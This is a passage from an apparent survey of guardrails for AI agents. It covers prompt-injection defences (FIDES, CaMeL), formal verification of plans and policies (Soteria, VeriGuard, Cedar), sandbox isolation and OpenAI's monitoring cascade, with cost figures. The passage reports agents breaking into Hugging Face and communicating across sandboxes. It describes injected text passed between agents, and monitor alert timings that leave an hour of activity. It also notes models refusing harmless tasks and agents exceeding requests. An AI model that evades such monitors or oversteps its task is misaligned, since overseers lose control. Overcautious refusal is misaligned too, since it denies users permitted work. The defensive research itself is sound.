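| Trusted | Outside address that the employee typed | Allowed | No untrusted text influenced the call |
| Untrusted | Manager | Allowed | The manager may read the file |
| Untrusted | Outside address | Blocked | A stranger may have prompted the call, and the recipient may not read the file |

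The setup in the last row stops the attack no matter how persuasive the email is. With the setup in the third row, a stranger could still make the assistant send the manager a file that nobody asked for.

Some tasks need only a little information from untrusted text, such as whether any email asks for a meeting. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer only yes or no. One bit is too small to carry an instruction, so a policy may then let the planning model act on the answer, although an attacker can still turn a no into a yes.

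FIDES prevents the direct copying of secret data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, a property called explicit secrecy. It does not stop an outsider from inferring secrets from the agent's behaviour. If the assistant emails a supplier only when the salary file contains a certain name, receiving the email reveals that the name is in the file.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which contains 97 harmless office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and none with the checks on. Weighted by the number of tasks in each group, their results give completion rates for the harmless tasks of 82% for the ordinary agent, 52% for FIDES, and 41% for an ordinary agent with policy checks but no variables. Hiding untrusted data in variables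 therefore recovered some of the task completions lost when policy checks were added.

The zero slightly overstates how well FIDES works. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES, which the team excluded after inspecting them. The team also labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company that installs FIDES would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use.

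*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on newer models and in teams of agents, where a coordinator delegates work to specialists. The study ran 949 attack cases for each model and setting. The three percentages in each cell are for no CaMeL, CaMeL on each agent separately, and multi-CaMeL, the paper's extension.

| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
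|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 86.6 / 73.2 / 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 69.1 / 53.6 / 52.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 78.4 / 38.1 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 42.3 / 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 27.8 / 13.4 / 7.2 |

Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

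In the few attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents, one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as trusted. In the email example, the coordinator might tell an email agent, "Send the manager this summary," and paste in a summary that contains the stranger's request. The email agent would then treat the whole message as coming from its user. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

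On AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion by 13 to 21 points without measurably improving its security. That loss would not be worthwhile if real attackers used only AgentDojo's attacks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large competition. CaMeL's guarantee does not depend on how clever the planted text is, so it is most useful where such attackers are likely and a mistake would have serious consequences.

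Most of the tasks that models could no longer complete needed an action that became apparent only after a tool returned its result, when the plan was already fixed. Completion rates generally fell less for stronger models. The drop also varies with the type of work. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate by only 8 percentage points.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to data-flow control because they match a protected agent that works without human help against an unprotected one that a careful company would not allow to act without approval. The team counted how many approvals each agent would need on AgentDojo, assuming that people would approve the correct actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals. FIDES completed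 50.1%, and Prudentia, the team's successor to FIDES, completed 59.1%.

Prudentia gives the planning model the labels and policies so the model can look for a plan that complies with them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduces fatigue, but a user who doesn't notice an instruction planted in the email endorses that instruction too.

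*APPA* (2026) helps an agent recover after a block by giving it a plan for completing the task within the policy. None of 720 attacks succeeded in one of its tests, and the agents completed 64% to 77% of tasks, depending on the model and setting.

### Harm within the limits

Data-flow control does not prevent an agent from making mistakes with trusted data. A coding agent can misread a request and rewrite the wrong file without leaving its sandbox or breaking any data-flow rule. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying inside the permitted workspace.

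Like a rule monitor, data-flow control can enforce only what its policies cover. *SPA* (2026) notes that systems with a separate, detailed policy for each tool depend more on complete policies than systems with one uniform rule for all data.

Policies are especially hard to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A "send email" tool has a clear meaning, but a click may log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had CaMeL write plans with branches for the many things a screen might show. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. It was also vulnerable to what the team calls branch steering, in which a deceptive screen element leads the agent down a harmful branch that the plan already contains.

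Labels can also spread until they block ordinary work. An assistant that opens one confidential file may have to treat everything it writes afterwards as confidential, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents with no way to relax a label. Limiting the sensitive tools to a few agents and letting agents communicate directly instead of through intermediaries each reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it. Someone or something therefore has to decide when a label can safely be removed, and if a person decides, approval fatigue becomes a problem again.

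### Establishing that isolation works

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board. Nobody had established that the sandboxes isolated the agents from one another, although this had been assumed.

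On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stronger requirements for its research systems:

- Workload isolation: any work that runs model-written or otherwise untrusted code needs a stronger sandbox. So does software that an attack could compromise while it processes a model's output.
- Network isolation: OpenAI separates riskier work from the internet. Compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to gain unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks.
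- Continuous security testing: OpenAI is removing vulnerable shared services, cutting back permanent privileges and collecting better security logs. It is also investing in models that test the boundaries with simulated attacks.

The network requirement is the most precise because it specifies a failure the system must withstand. A tester can take over one service and check whether that opens a route to the outside. Passing this test would not rule out a single configuration error that weakens two barriers at once, which is one reason to test again after every change.

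OpenAI had only started to implement these requirements when it published them. It applied the strictest version to Astra, a forthcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities, and to other cybersecurity work. It also expanded its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Some of Astra's training and testing already met the new standard, but many other workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to the new environments. The statement includes no results from the simulated attacks, so it is not yet evidence that the isolation works.

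## Formal proofs about rules, plans and policies

A formal proof covers every case that a mathematical description of the system allows, whereas testing a sandbox or a monitor covers only the cases that somebody tries. Static verification means completing such a proof before anything runs. The result still depends on the description. If the formula for a rule doesn't match what the company wants, proving that the agent follows it gives false confidence.

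### Four claims that someone might prove

People can mean quite different things when they call a guardrail "formally verified".

| Subject of the proof | Claim | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy engine | The program always returns the verdict that the rules imply | The rules are wrong |
| The policy | The rules never contradict each other or leave a case undecided | The rules are consistent but not what the company meant |
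| The plan | Every way of carrying out the plan keeps to the policy | The agent departs from the plan, or a tool doesn't work as described |
| The model | None of its outputs are harmful | Nobody can currently prove this for a large model |

A policy engine is an ordinary program with a precisely defined job, so established software verification methods apply to it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, as formally verified. The Lean core of *Agenra* is another example.

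To find contradictions in a policy, developers can use a solver, the kind of program that Agent-C runs on its traces. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a case from Amazon's work on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. A language model had translated two passages into these rules:

flight operated ∧ passenger did not travel ⇒ no refund

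airline denied boarding ⇒ refund

Suppose the airline denies a passenger boarding and the flight leaves without them. The rules then imply both a refund and no refund. A human reader would treat denied boarding as an exception to the general rule, but the translation lost that connection. A solver can similarly look for gaps, which are cases where the rules imply neither answer.

A plan has a limited number of steps and branches, so a program can check every route through it. The model has already written the plan, so the proof does not require predicting what the model will output.

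### Why harmless outputs are out of reach

The nearest existing work on models themselves is certified robustness. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance r, a certificate proves that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

For an image classifier, the distance might measure how much each pixel changes, so the certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the label. For text, the permitted changes might be swaps of single words for synonyms. This helps against attackers who make small changes, but the certificate establishes only that the label is stable, and a stable label can still be wrong. The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who translates a harmful request into another language, which changes every word but keeps the meaning.

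A proof that a model is harmless would also need a formal definition of harm. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the verification methods of the time could handle only "simple" properties, and it proposes using a second neural network to define more complex ones. For a chatbot, that network could be a harm classifier. The proof would then show that the model never outputs anything the classifier flags, but the model could still output harmful text that the classifier misses.

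Language models are also hard to verify because of their size and the number of possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. Proof methods cover many inputs at once by using approximations, which tend to become less precise with each layer of the network. Developers of verified guardrails therefore usually prove properties of the software around the model rather than of the model itself.

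### How Soteria checks a plan

Soteria (He et al.) proves as much as it can about an agent's plan before any tool runs. Each application needs specifications, a contract for each tool, and a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a booking. A language model drafts the specifications and contracts, and people check them against the policy.

In a contract, the precondition is the requirement on a tool's inputs, and the postcondition is the guarantee about its result. The proof assumes that the postconditions hold.

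When a request comes in, the model writes a plan as a graph. Each state is a stage of the task, and each transition to another state performs at most one action. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the agent may take it. Suppose a passenger wants to cancel a reservation and the model writes this plan, shown here in simplified form:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(id)       -> CHECK_AGE
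CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since(resv.created)  -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                     -> CANCEL
              otherwise                        -> NOT_PERMITTED
CANCEL:       cancel_reservation(id)           -> DONE
```

The plan checks when the passenger booked but not whether they have already flown. Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, together with a list of statements to prove. Σ(s) stands for everything known about the plan's variables when the plan reaches state s.

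- Contracts: for every tool call with guard g and precondition P, Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P. The plan never calls a tool with invalid inputs.
- Progress: for every state with guards g₁ to gₙ, Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, where ∨ means "or". The agent always has a way forward. If the guards in CHECK_RULES were "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would leave the agent stuck. Soteria also rejects plans with states that no route can reach.
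- Policy: every specification holds at every end point of the plan.

To check the policy, Soteria adds a log, used only in the proof, for each tool that the specifications mention. The cancellation rule then requires that for every entry in the cancellation log, the flown-check log contain an earlier entry with the same reservation number and the result "true". On the route to DONE, the cancellation log has one entry and the flown-check log has none, so the requirement isn't met. Dafny reports the failure, and Soteria tells the model which rule the plan breaks.

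The model then repairs the plan and Soteria checks it again, with up to eight retries in the main tests. Because the flown-check tool can return "false", the plan must both call the tool and include a guard that allows the cancellation only if the result is "true".

Sub-plans make these proofs easier. If a passenger wants a cancellation and a refund, the model can combine a sub-plan for each, and the proof of the combined plan uses only the sub-plans' contracts. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8. The share of planning rounds that produced a fully verified plan rose from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

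Proofs about plans can also cover obligations to do something later, which are hard to enforce with a monitor. For example, one specification for Toolathlon requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Soteria rejects plans with loops, so every path through an accepted plan ends, and Dafny can check that each successful path includes that read.

By default, Soteria shows the plan to the model as a list of remaining steps, but the model can still choose other tool calls, even if the plan is fully verified. A monitor checks each call against the same specifications and blocks violations. If some specifications remain unproved after the retries, Soteria uses the best plan it has and relies on the monitor to enforce them. In a stricter mode, the agent can make only the calls in a fully verified plan. That mode would block harmless calls outside the plan, such as looking up a second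 reservation when a passenger asks about it along the way.

### What the proofs add

He and colleagues compared Soteria with three other guardrails on their 207 airline, retail and Toolathlon tasks. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, used an LLM judge to check each call against the written policy. AgentSpec used Soteria's specifications, translated into its own rule language. Agent Behavioral Contracts used code to check preconditions and other constraints.

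Each cell in the table lists the safe success rate (%) with no guardrail, with the best of the three other guardrails, and with Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34 / 50 / 60 | 20.2 / 19.3 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 / 36 / 62 | 34.2 / 38.6 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 0 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 / 26 / 70 | 31.6 / 29.8 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 2.3 / 9.3 |
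| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52 / 56 / 88 | 46.5 / 38.6 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 9.3 / 18.6 |

Soteria did best in all twelve comparisons, while the best of the other guardrails often did worse than using no guardrail. Soteria's largest gain was with Opus on retail tasks, which Opus often failed to finish without a guardrail because it was too cautious. The plan specified which change to make and when. Much of the gain therefore came from finishing more tasks, and the rest came from fewer violations.

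He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives safe success, then conformance, as percentages.

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44 / 74 | 32 / 54 |
| Plan with proofs | 46 / 80 | 32 / 56 |
| Proofs and sub-plans | 50 / 80 | 38 / 58 |
| Proofs, sub-plans and monitor | 60 / 100 | 62 / 100 |

Adding proofs to the plan increased the number of safely completed tasks, out of 50, by one for GPT-5.4-mini and by none for Gemini. Then adding the monitor increased it by five for GPT-5.4-mini and twelve for Gemini. The proofs did little on their own because the model was free to depart from its plan. They may matter more once a monitor is in place, since a blocked agent can turn to a good plan for another way to proceed, but the experiment didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan or with no plan.

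The closest alternative is AgentSpec, which enforced the translated rules without a plan. Over five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec averaged 48.0% safe success and Soteria 50.8%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Soteria had only three planning retries in these runs. The 32-point gap with Opus comes from one run but is too wide to plausibly be noise. Verified planning therefore seems to help stronger models considerably, but its benefit over a rule monitor is uncertain for GPT-5.4-mini.

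### What 100% conformance measures

Soteria reached 100% conformance with every model on every benchmark. As with Agent-C, this result largely follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same specifications that define a violation. If a specification is too loose to rule out a bad action, the monitor allows it and the action counts as conformant.

He and colleagues also corrected some wrongly encoded specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is good practice for a company encoding its own rules, but these changes mean that the 207 tasks are not an independent test of the specifications. The 100% result is good evidence that the monitor blocks what it should under the formulas, but almost no evidence that the formulas match the airline's policy.

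At least two of the published formulas appear looser than the policy. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. For n passengers, the formula requires

amount = 100n ∨ amount = 50n.

It does not connect the amount to what happened. Another specification requires the flight to have been cancelled or delayed, but accepts either. An agent could therefore pay a family of four $400 for a delay, twice what the policy allows, and still conform. The formula for cancellations accepts any customer with insurance, although the insurance covers only health and weather reasons. One of He and colleagues' example plans does check the reason. The published formulas are abbreviated, so the code that ran may be stricter.

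Specifications can also be stricter than users need. Without a guardrail, Opus completed 13 of the 43 Toolathlon tasks, but only five without a violation. With Soteria, it completed eight, all without violations. Haiku completed seven tasks without a guardrail and four with Soteria. Since many of the violations were only housekeeping lapses, some users would prefer to have the 13 tasks completed, even with violations.

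### Checking a fixed workflow

Some applications follow routes that a developer has fixed in advance instead of making a new plan for every request. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks such workflows before release. The program extracts a graph from an application built with any of four common agent frameworks. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the edges show which step can follow which.

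In one example, an email agent sorts messages into urgent and normal. The developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal messages but forgets to connect this step to the one that sends them. A runtime guardrail wouldn't reveal the mistake until a normal message got stuck. Agentproof finds the dead end immediately and prints the route that leads to it.

It can also check that a person must approve every use of a sensitive tool. To do this, it removes all the human steps from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches the tool, some route avoids approval. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes, while the workflows in the study had 5 to 12.

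Xavier and colleagues found that five of 18 workflows had structural defects and ten had no human step. They wrote the workflows themselves and included typical mistakes, so the results show that the program finds defects but don't measure how common defects are. The program can also misread an application. In the LangGraph framework, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in the step's name, so a human step called "manager_approval" would cause a false alarm.

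The graph does not describe what the model writes at each step, and Xavier and colleagues leave that to runtime guardrails. Dantas and colleagues add that most deployed agents choose their actions as they go, so they have no complete graph to check in advance. Soteria avoids this problem by having the model commit to a new plan for each request or conversation turn.

### Policies that a model writes

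Writing formulas and policy code by hand takes expertise, so several projects have a language model do it. This is called autoformalization. In *VeriGuard*, a system from Google, a model turns a request in ordinary language into a Python function that allows or denies an action. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, then refine the function in stages:

1. A model looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
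2. A model writes tests, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
3. A program called Nagini tries to prove {C_pre} p {C_post}. This means that if the conditions C_pre hold before function p runs, the conditions C_post will hold afterwards. A failed proof leads to another revision.

The verified function then checks the agent's actions as they occur. But a language model also wrote the conditions in step 3, so the function and the conditions can contain the same misunderstanding, and the proof will still succeed.

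Errors can also enter after the proof, through the function's inputs. These must be definite values, such as the number of hours since booking, and in Miculicich and colleagues' experiments a language model extracts them from the agent's data. If a passenger falsely claims to have booked ten hours ago and the model passes on "10", the function will allow the cancellation, as it should for that input. An application could avoid this by reading the booking time from the database, though this would make it somewhat less flexible.

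Mondl and colleagues translate policies into Cedar instead. One model writes the rules, and ordinary software checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have an effect. A second model then judges whether the rules match the original text. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so for a rule such as the airline's flown-flight check, the application would have to keep one and supply it with each request.

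Mondl and colleagues tested this on a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Other researchers had earlier coded 23 of these rules by hand. With those 23 in force, the agent broke none of them in 300 recorded runs on ordinary tasks. When Mondl and colleagues replayed the same runs against their Cedar rules, 167 were blocked. An agent can therefore follow every rule on a short list while breaking many others.

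The Cedar rules may also be too strict to use, a problem that automatic checks for consistency cannot rule out. They blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Two of the most common reasons were that the agent had not restated the patient's identity and that it had not obtained confirmation. A live agent might have done both after being blocked, but these runs were recordings, and Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the rules.

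### How often translation goes wrong

The best-known figures on translation errors come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of simple planning problems, such as stacking blocks, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A conventional planning program can then solve the translated problem.

Many different PDDL texts can describe the same problem, so the team could not rely on comparing the wording. It converted each translation and the correct answer into graphs of objects and facts, added any facts that the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs had the same structure. For GPT-4o, 96.1% of the translations were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem with a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. About three quarters of the solvable translations would have produced a correct plan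 for the wrong task.

The 24.8% is best read as proof that a model's output can be valid in form much more often than it is correct in meaning, and not as a current error rate for safety rules. GPT-4o is several generations old, and stacking blocks is not much like enforcing a refund policy. *PDDLCoder* (2026) also notes that Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains.

Newer models do much better on related tasks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 with a PDDL planner solved every problem in three of four test sets and over 90% in the other. But success at planning is only indirect evidence of faithful translation. A mistranslated goal usually makes the plan fail visibly, whereas a prohibition translated too loosely still lets every permitted task succeed, so nobody notices the error until an agent does something the company meant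 to forbid.

The target language also makes a large difference. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested how well Google's Gemma 4 31B expressed rules in several formal languages after reasoning step by step. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 0.99 out of 1 in CPMpy, a Python library with readable names and operators, and 0.72 in DIMACS, a format that represents everything as numbered variables. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a similar gap. Developers can therefore reduce errors by choosing a language that resembles the code models have learned from.

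Dantas and colleagues found no study with a rate of errors in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. They searched in May 2026, so later models may have a lower rate.

### Catching a bad translation

One remedy is to translate the same text several times and compare the results. In Amazon's service, Automated Reasoning checks, a language model first turns a company's policy into logical rules. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three models separately translate the answer into premises P and a conclusion C. A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. If they do, it checks whether the policy M and the premises together imply the conclusion:

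M ∧ P ⊨ C.

The service approves the answer only if they do. Otherwise it reports the problem, for instance that the answer contradicts the policy or depends on a fact nobody mentioned.

An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4% for Amazon's service. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, of which there were 10 in 1,689. By this definition, a system that never approved anything would score 100%. Amazon's service approved only 179 answers, so 5.6% of its approvals were wrong, and it approved just 14.9% of the answers that deserved approval. An LLM judge, also run three times, approved more than twice as many answers and made 30 wrong approvals, which was 7.6% of its approvals. Amazon's service therefore made fewer wrong approvals mostly because it approved fewer answers.

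Amazon's service did this without any human review of the rules. An and colleagues used 62 test cases to compare a raw translation of the Ryanair policy with one that a person had revised. The revision cut wrong approvals from two to none and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44 possible. The test was small, and the reviser had already used about two-thirds of the cases.

Reviewers need help to find such errors. Amazon's tool displays each rule in structured English for people who can't read logic, and uses a solver to generate test cases. He et al. went through each policy clause by clause and checked that every enforceable rule about changing data had a specification.

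Another approach is to test a formula on concrete cases. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (2025) uses a puzzle in which two technicians, Stacy and Yolanda, never repair the same type of machine. A faulty translation of this rule leaves out some types, and a solver finds that the translation allows both technicians to repair televisions. The same method would expose the flaw in Soteria's compensation formula. A reviewer would only need to check whether the formula permits a payment of $400 to four passengers for a delay.

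Automatic feedback during translation helps with some errors. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses feedback from a planner, which can catch problems that have no solution. On Planetarium, however, most of the wrong translations were solvable. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) goes further by training a translator with rewards for formulas that pass verification.

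*FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the possible readings of a sentence from its grammar and certifies a formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. If the check is inconclusive, the program abstains. A certificate does not establish which reading the company intended.

Sometimes the original text is itself ambiguous. Under Ryanair's policy, passengers may get a refund if their flight is at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this includes passengers who took the flight anyway. A translator can write a precise formula for either reading, but someone at the airline has to decide which one is the rule.

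## What it costs to build, run and maintain guardrails

A prompt can leave a question like Ryanair's unanswered. A developer can type "refund passengers whose flight was at least five hours late" in under a minute, and the model will interpret it each time a passenger asks. An enforced rule must give a definite result in every case, so someone has to decide what it means before anyone can build the check.

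### Making the rule decidable

Suppose an online shop wants its agent to refund only orders less than 30 days old, unless the item arrived damaged. To enforce this, a developer needs to know whether the 30 days start at purchase or at delivery, and which database field holds that date. The developer must also decide what to do if the order record fails to load. Blocking the refund annoys a customer who is owed one, but allowing it gives people a way around the rule. It may not be possible to check in code whether an item was damaged, so those requests have to go to a person or a second model. None of this takes much programming, and most of the time goes into getting answers, several of which have to come from finance or customer service.

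He et al. spent a few hours on each of Soteria's three benchmarks turning the policy into specifications. The specifications were compact, with 24 formulas for the airline benchmark, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. If the airline benchmark took four hours, each formula took about ten minutes. A language model wrote the first drafts, and most of the time went into reading the policy and checking those drafts.

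A company would probably take longer. He and colleagues know formal verification well, started from finished policy documents and a fixed set of tools, and needed nobody's approval. The estimate may also leave out the time they later spent correcting the formulas.

### Collecting examples for a classifier

A classifier needs examples instead of formulas. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe one that Airbnb uses to screen content for violations of its price transparency policy. They fine-tuned a small open model from Google on hundreds of thousands of examples from Airbnb's users. This raised its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the policy) and recall (the share of violations it catches), from 0.563 to 0.902, about as good as the best commercial models they tested. A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples improved the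 small untuned models only modestly.

Few companies have that much data. Labeling 200,000 examples by hand at 30 seconds each would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year for one person.

Developers can avoid this by renting a decision model, a ready-made model that answers a question with a probability instead of generating text, but they still need some labelled cases. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, tested six such models on 100 traces from an apartment-leasing agent, which people had marked as passing or failing. The models flag a trace when its score reaches 0.50, a default that developers can change. Husain and Saha give the example of a model that scores every failure 0.40 and every good trace 0.10. This model separates the two perfectly but catches none of the failures at the default threshold.

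With thresholds chosen to suit the task, three of the six models could reach 80% on both precision and recall. At five minutes per trace, labelling 100 traces takes about eight hours. That is little work, but it gives only a rough estimate. If 20 of the traces are failures, each one the model catches or misses changes its measured recall by five percentage points.

### Computing

Whether a company should rent a classifier or run its own depends mainly on traffic. A graphics processor costs the same whether it is busy or idle, and Airbnb's classifier can handle thousands of requests a minute on one. Gibson and Elmalaha calculate that at that volume, doing the same job with GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about a hundred times as much. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, those models are cheaper than a dedicated processor. Thirty requests a minute is about 43,000 a day, more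 than many small companies receive.

A rule monitor needs hardly any computing, but Soteria's planning needs more. The table gives the average price of the model calls for Claude Opus 4.6 in tests by He and colleagues. The last column is that price divided by the safe success rate, or the cost per task the agent completed without breaking a rule. Each cell lists the values for no guardrail, the rule monitor AgentSpec, and Soteria, in that order.

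| Tasks | Cost per task | Cost per safely completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.318 / $0.344 / $0.796 | $0.61 / $0.61 / $0.90 |
| Retail | $0.370 / $0.382 / $0.640 | $0.80 / $1.01 / $0.71 |
| Toolathlon | $0.972 / $0.933 / $0.431 | $8.36 / $10.03 / $2.32 |

On the airline tasks, Soteria cost two and a half times as much as using no guardrail because it wrote a new plan at every turn of the conversation. It also cost more per task in retail, but it completed so many more tasks safely that the cost per safely completed task was lower.

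On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, running the agent with Soteria cost less than half as much as running it without a guardrail. He et al. explain that the plan avoids wasted steps. Some of the saving probably comes from the agent doing less, though, since Opus completed 13 of the tasks without a guardrail and 8 with Soteria.

### Delay

Airbnb's classifier decides whether content can go online, so it has to return a score within 200 milliseconds, which is too fast for a general-purpose model. The table compares the classifier with Soteria's planner, which runs once per turn.

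| Check | Median delay | 99% finish within |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb's fine-tuned classifier | 0.035 s | about 0.085 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a classifier | about 0.9 s | several seconds |
| Soteria's planner with GPT-5.4-mini | 0.53 s | 7.95 s |
| Soteria's planner with Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.67 s | 7.84 s |

A customer might not notice one 0.9-second delay, but if an agent makes 20 tool calls and waits for a verdict on each, the task takes 18 seconds longer. With a 35-millisecond classifier, it takes 0.7 seconds longer.

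Checking fixed rules adds so little time that other effects can outweigh it. In airline tests by He and colleagues, the median step took about one second with Soteria's monitor and about 2.5 seconds without it. They think the monitor saved time by preventing mistakes that the agent would have had to repair.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

Thorough monitoring of powerful agents is much more expensive than any of these checks. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. On 7 August 2026, it extended the monitoring to all other tool use by Astra.

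The system is a cascade in which activation probes run on every token the model produces and pass suspicious activity to more expensive stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these stages as a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The automated stages examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of its activity for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

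OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for an hour after the system first flags it. This response is fast enough to interrupt a long campaign like the one against Hugging Face, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and sandboxes and permissions have to prevent that kind of damage.

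OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related content add only about 1%, but they check a conversation, while OpenAI's later stages analyze long records of an agent's work. For example, if the probes used almost no compute, the overhead would reach 20% if the system escalated 5% of activity and used four times as much compute to investigate it as the agent had used to produce it. The actual share varies a great deal between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the figure reflects internal research, so it does not indicate what a customer would pay to monitor a chatbot.

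Adding safeguards late also delayed OpenAI's research. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tested and strengthened its research environments and extended the monitoring. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no sum. In the week after OpenAI found that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, the computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the computing assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

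### Wrongly refused users

False alarms cost money even when the check is cheap. On Airbnb's policy, GPT-6.1 Sol had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.82, so 18 of every 100 items it flagged were legitimate. If Airbnb had used the model, the people who wrote those items could not have published them, and some would have contacted support. Gibson and Elmalaha also note that GPT-6.1 Sol returns a verdict without a score, so the only way to reduce its false alarms is to rewrite the prompt.

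An agent can also stall after a guardrail blocks it. The company then pays the verifier tax, which covers the whole conversation and an employee's time to finish the job.

### Testing, and testing again

Experts are expensive, and so is the computing they need to examine agents. When METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that this cost roughly $400,000 in API credits and that the team still doubted whether the AI's account was accurate. The incident was unusually large, and a routine test of a customer-service agent would cost far less. But a company whose agents produce logs on that scale would probably find them expensive to read even with AI.

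Testing is also a recurring cost, because a guardrail that worked last month may not suit this month's application.

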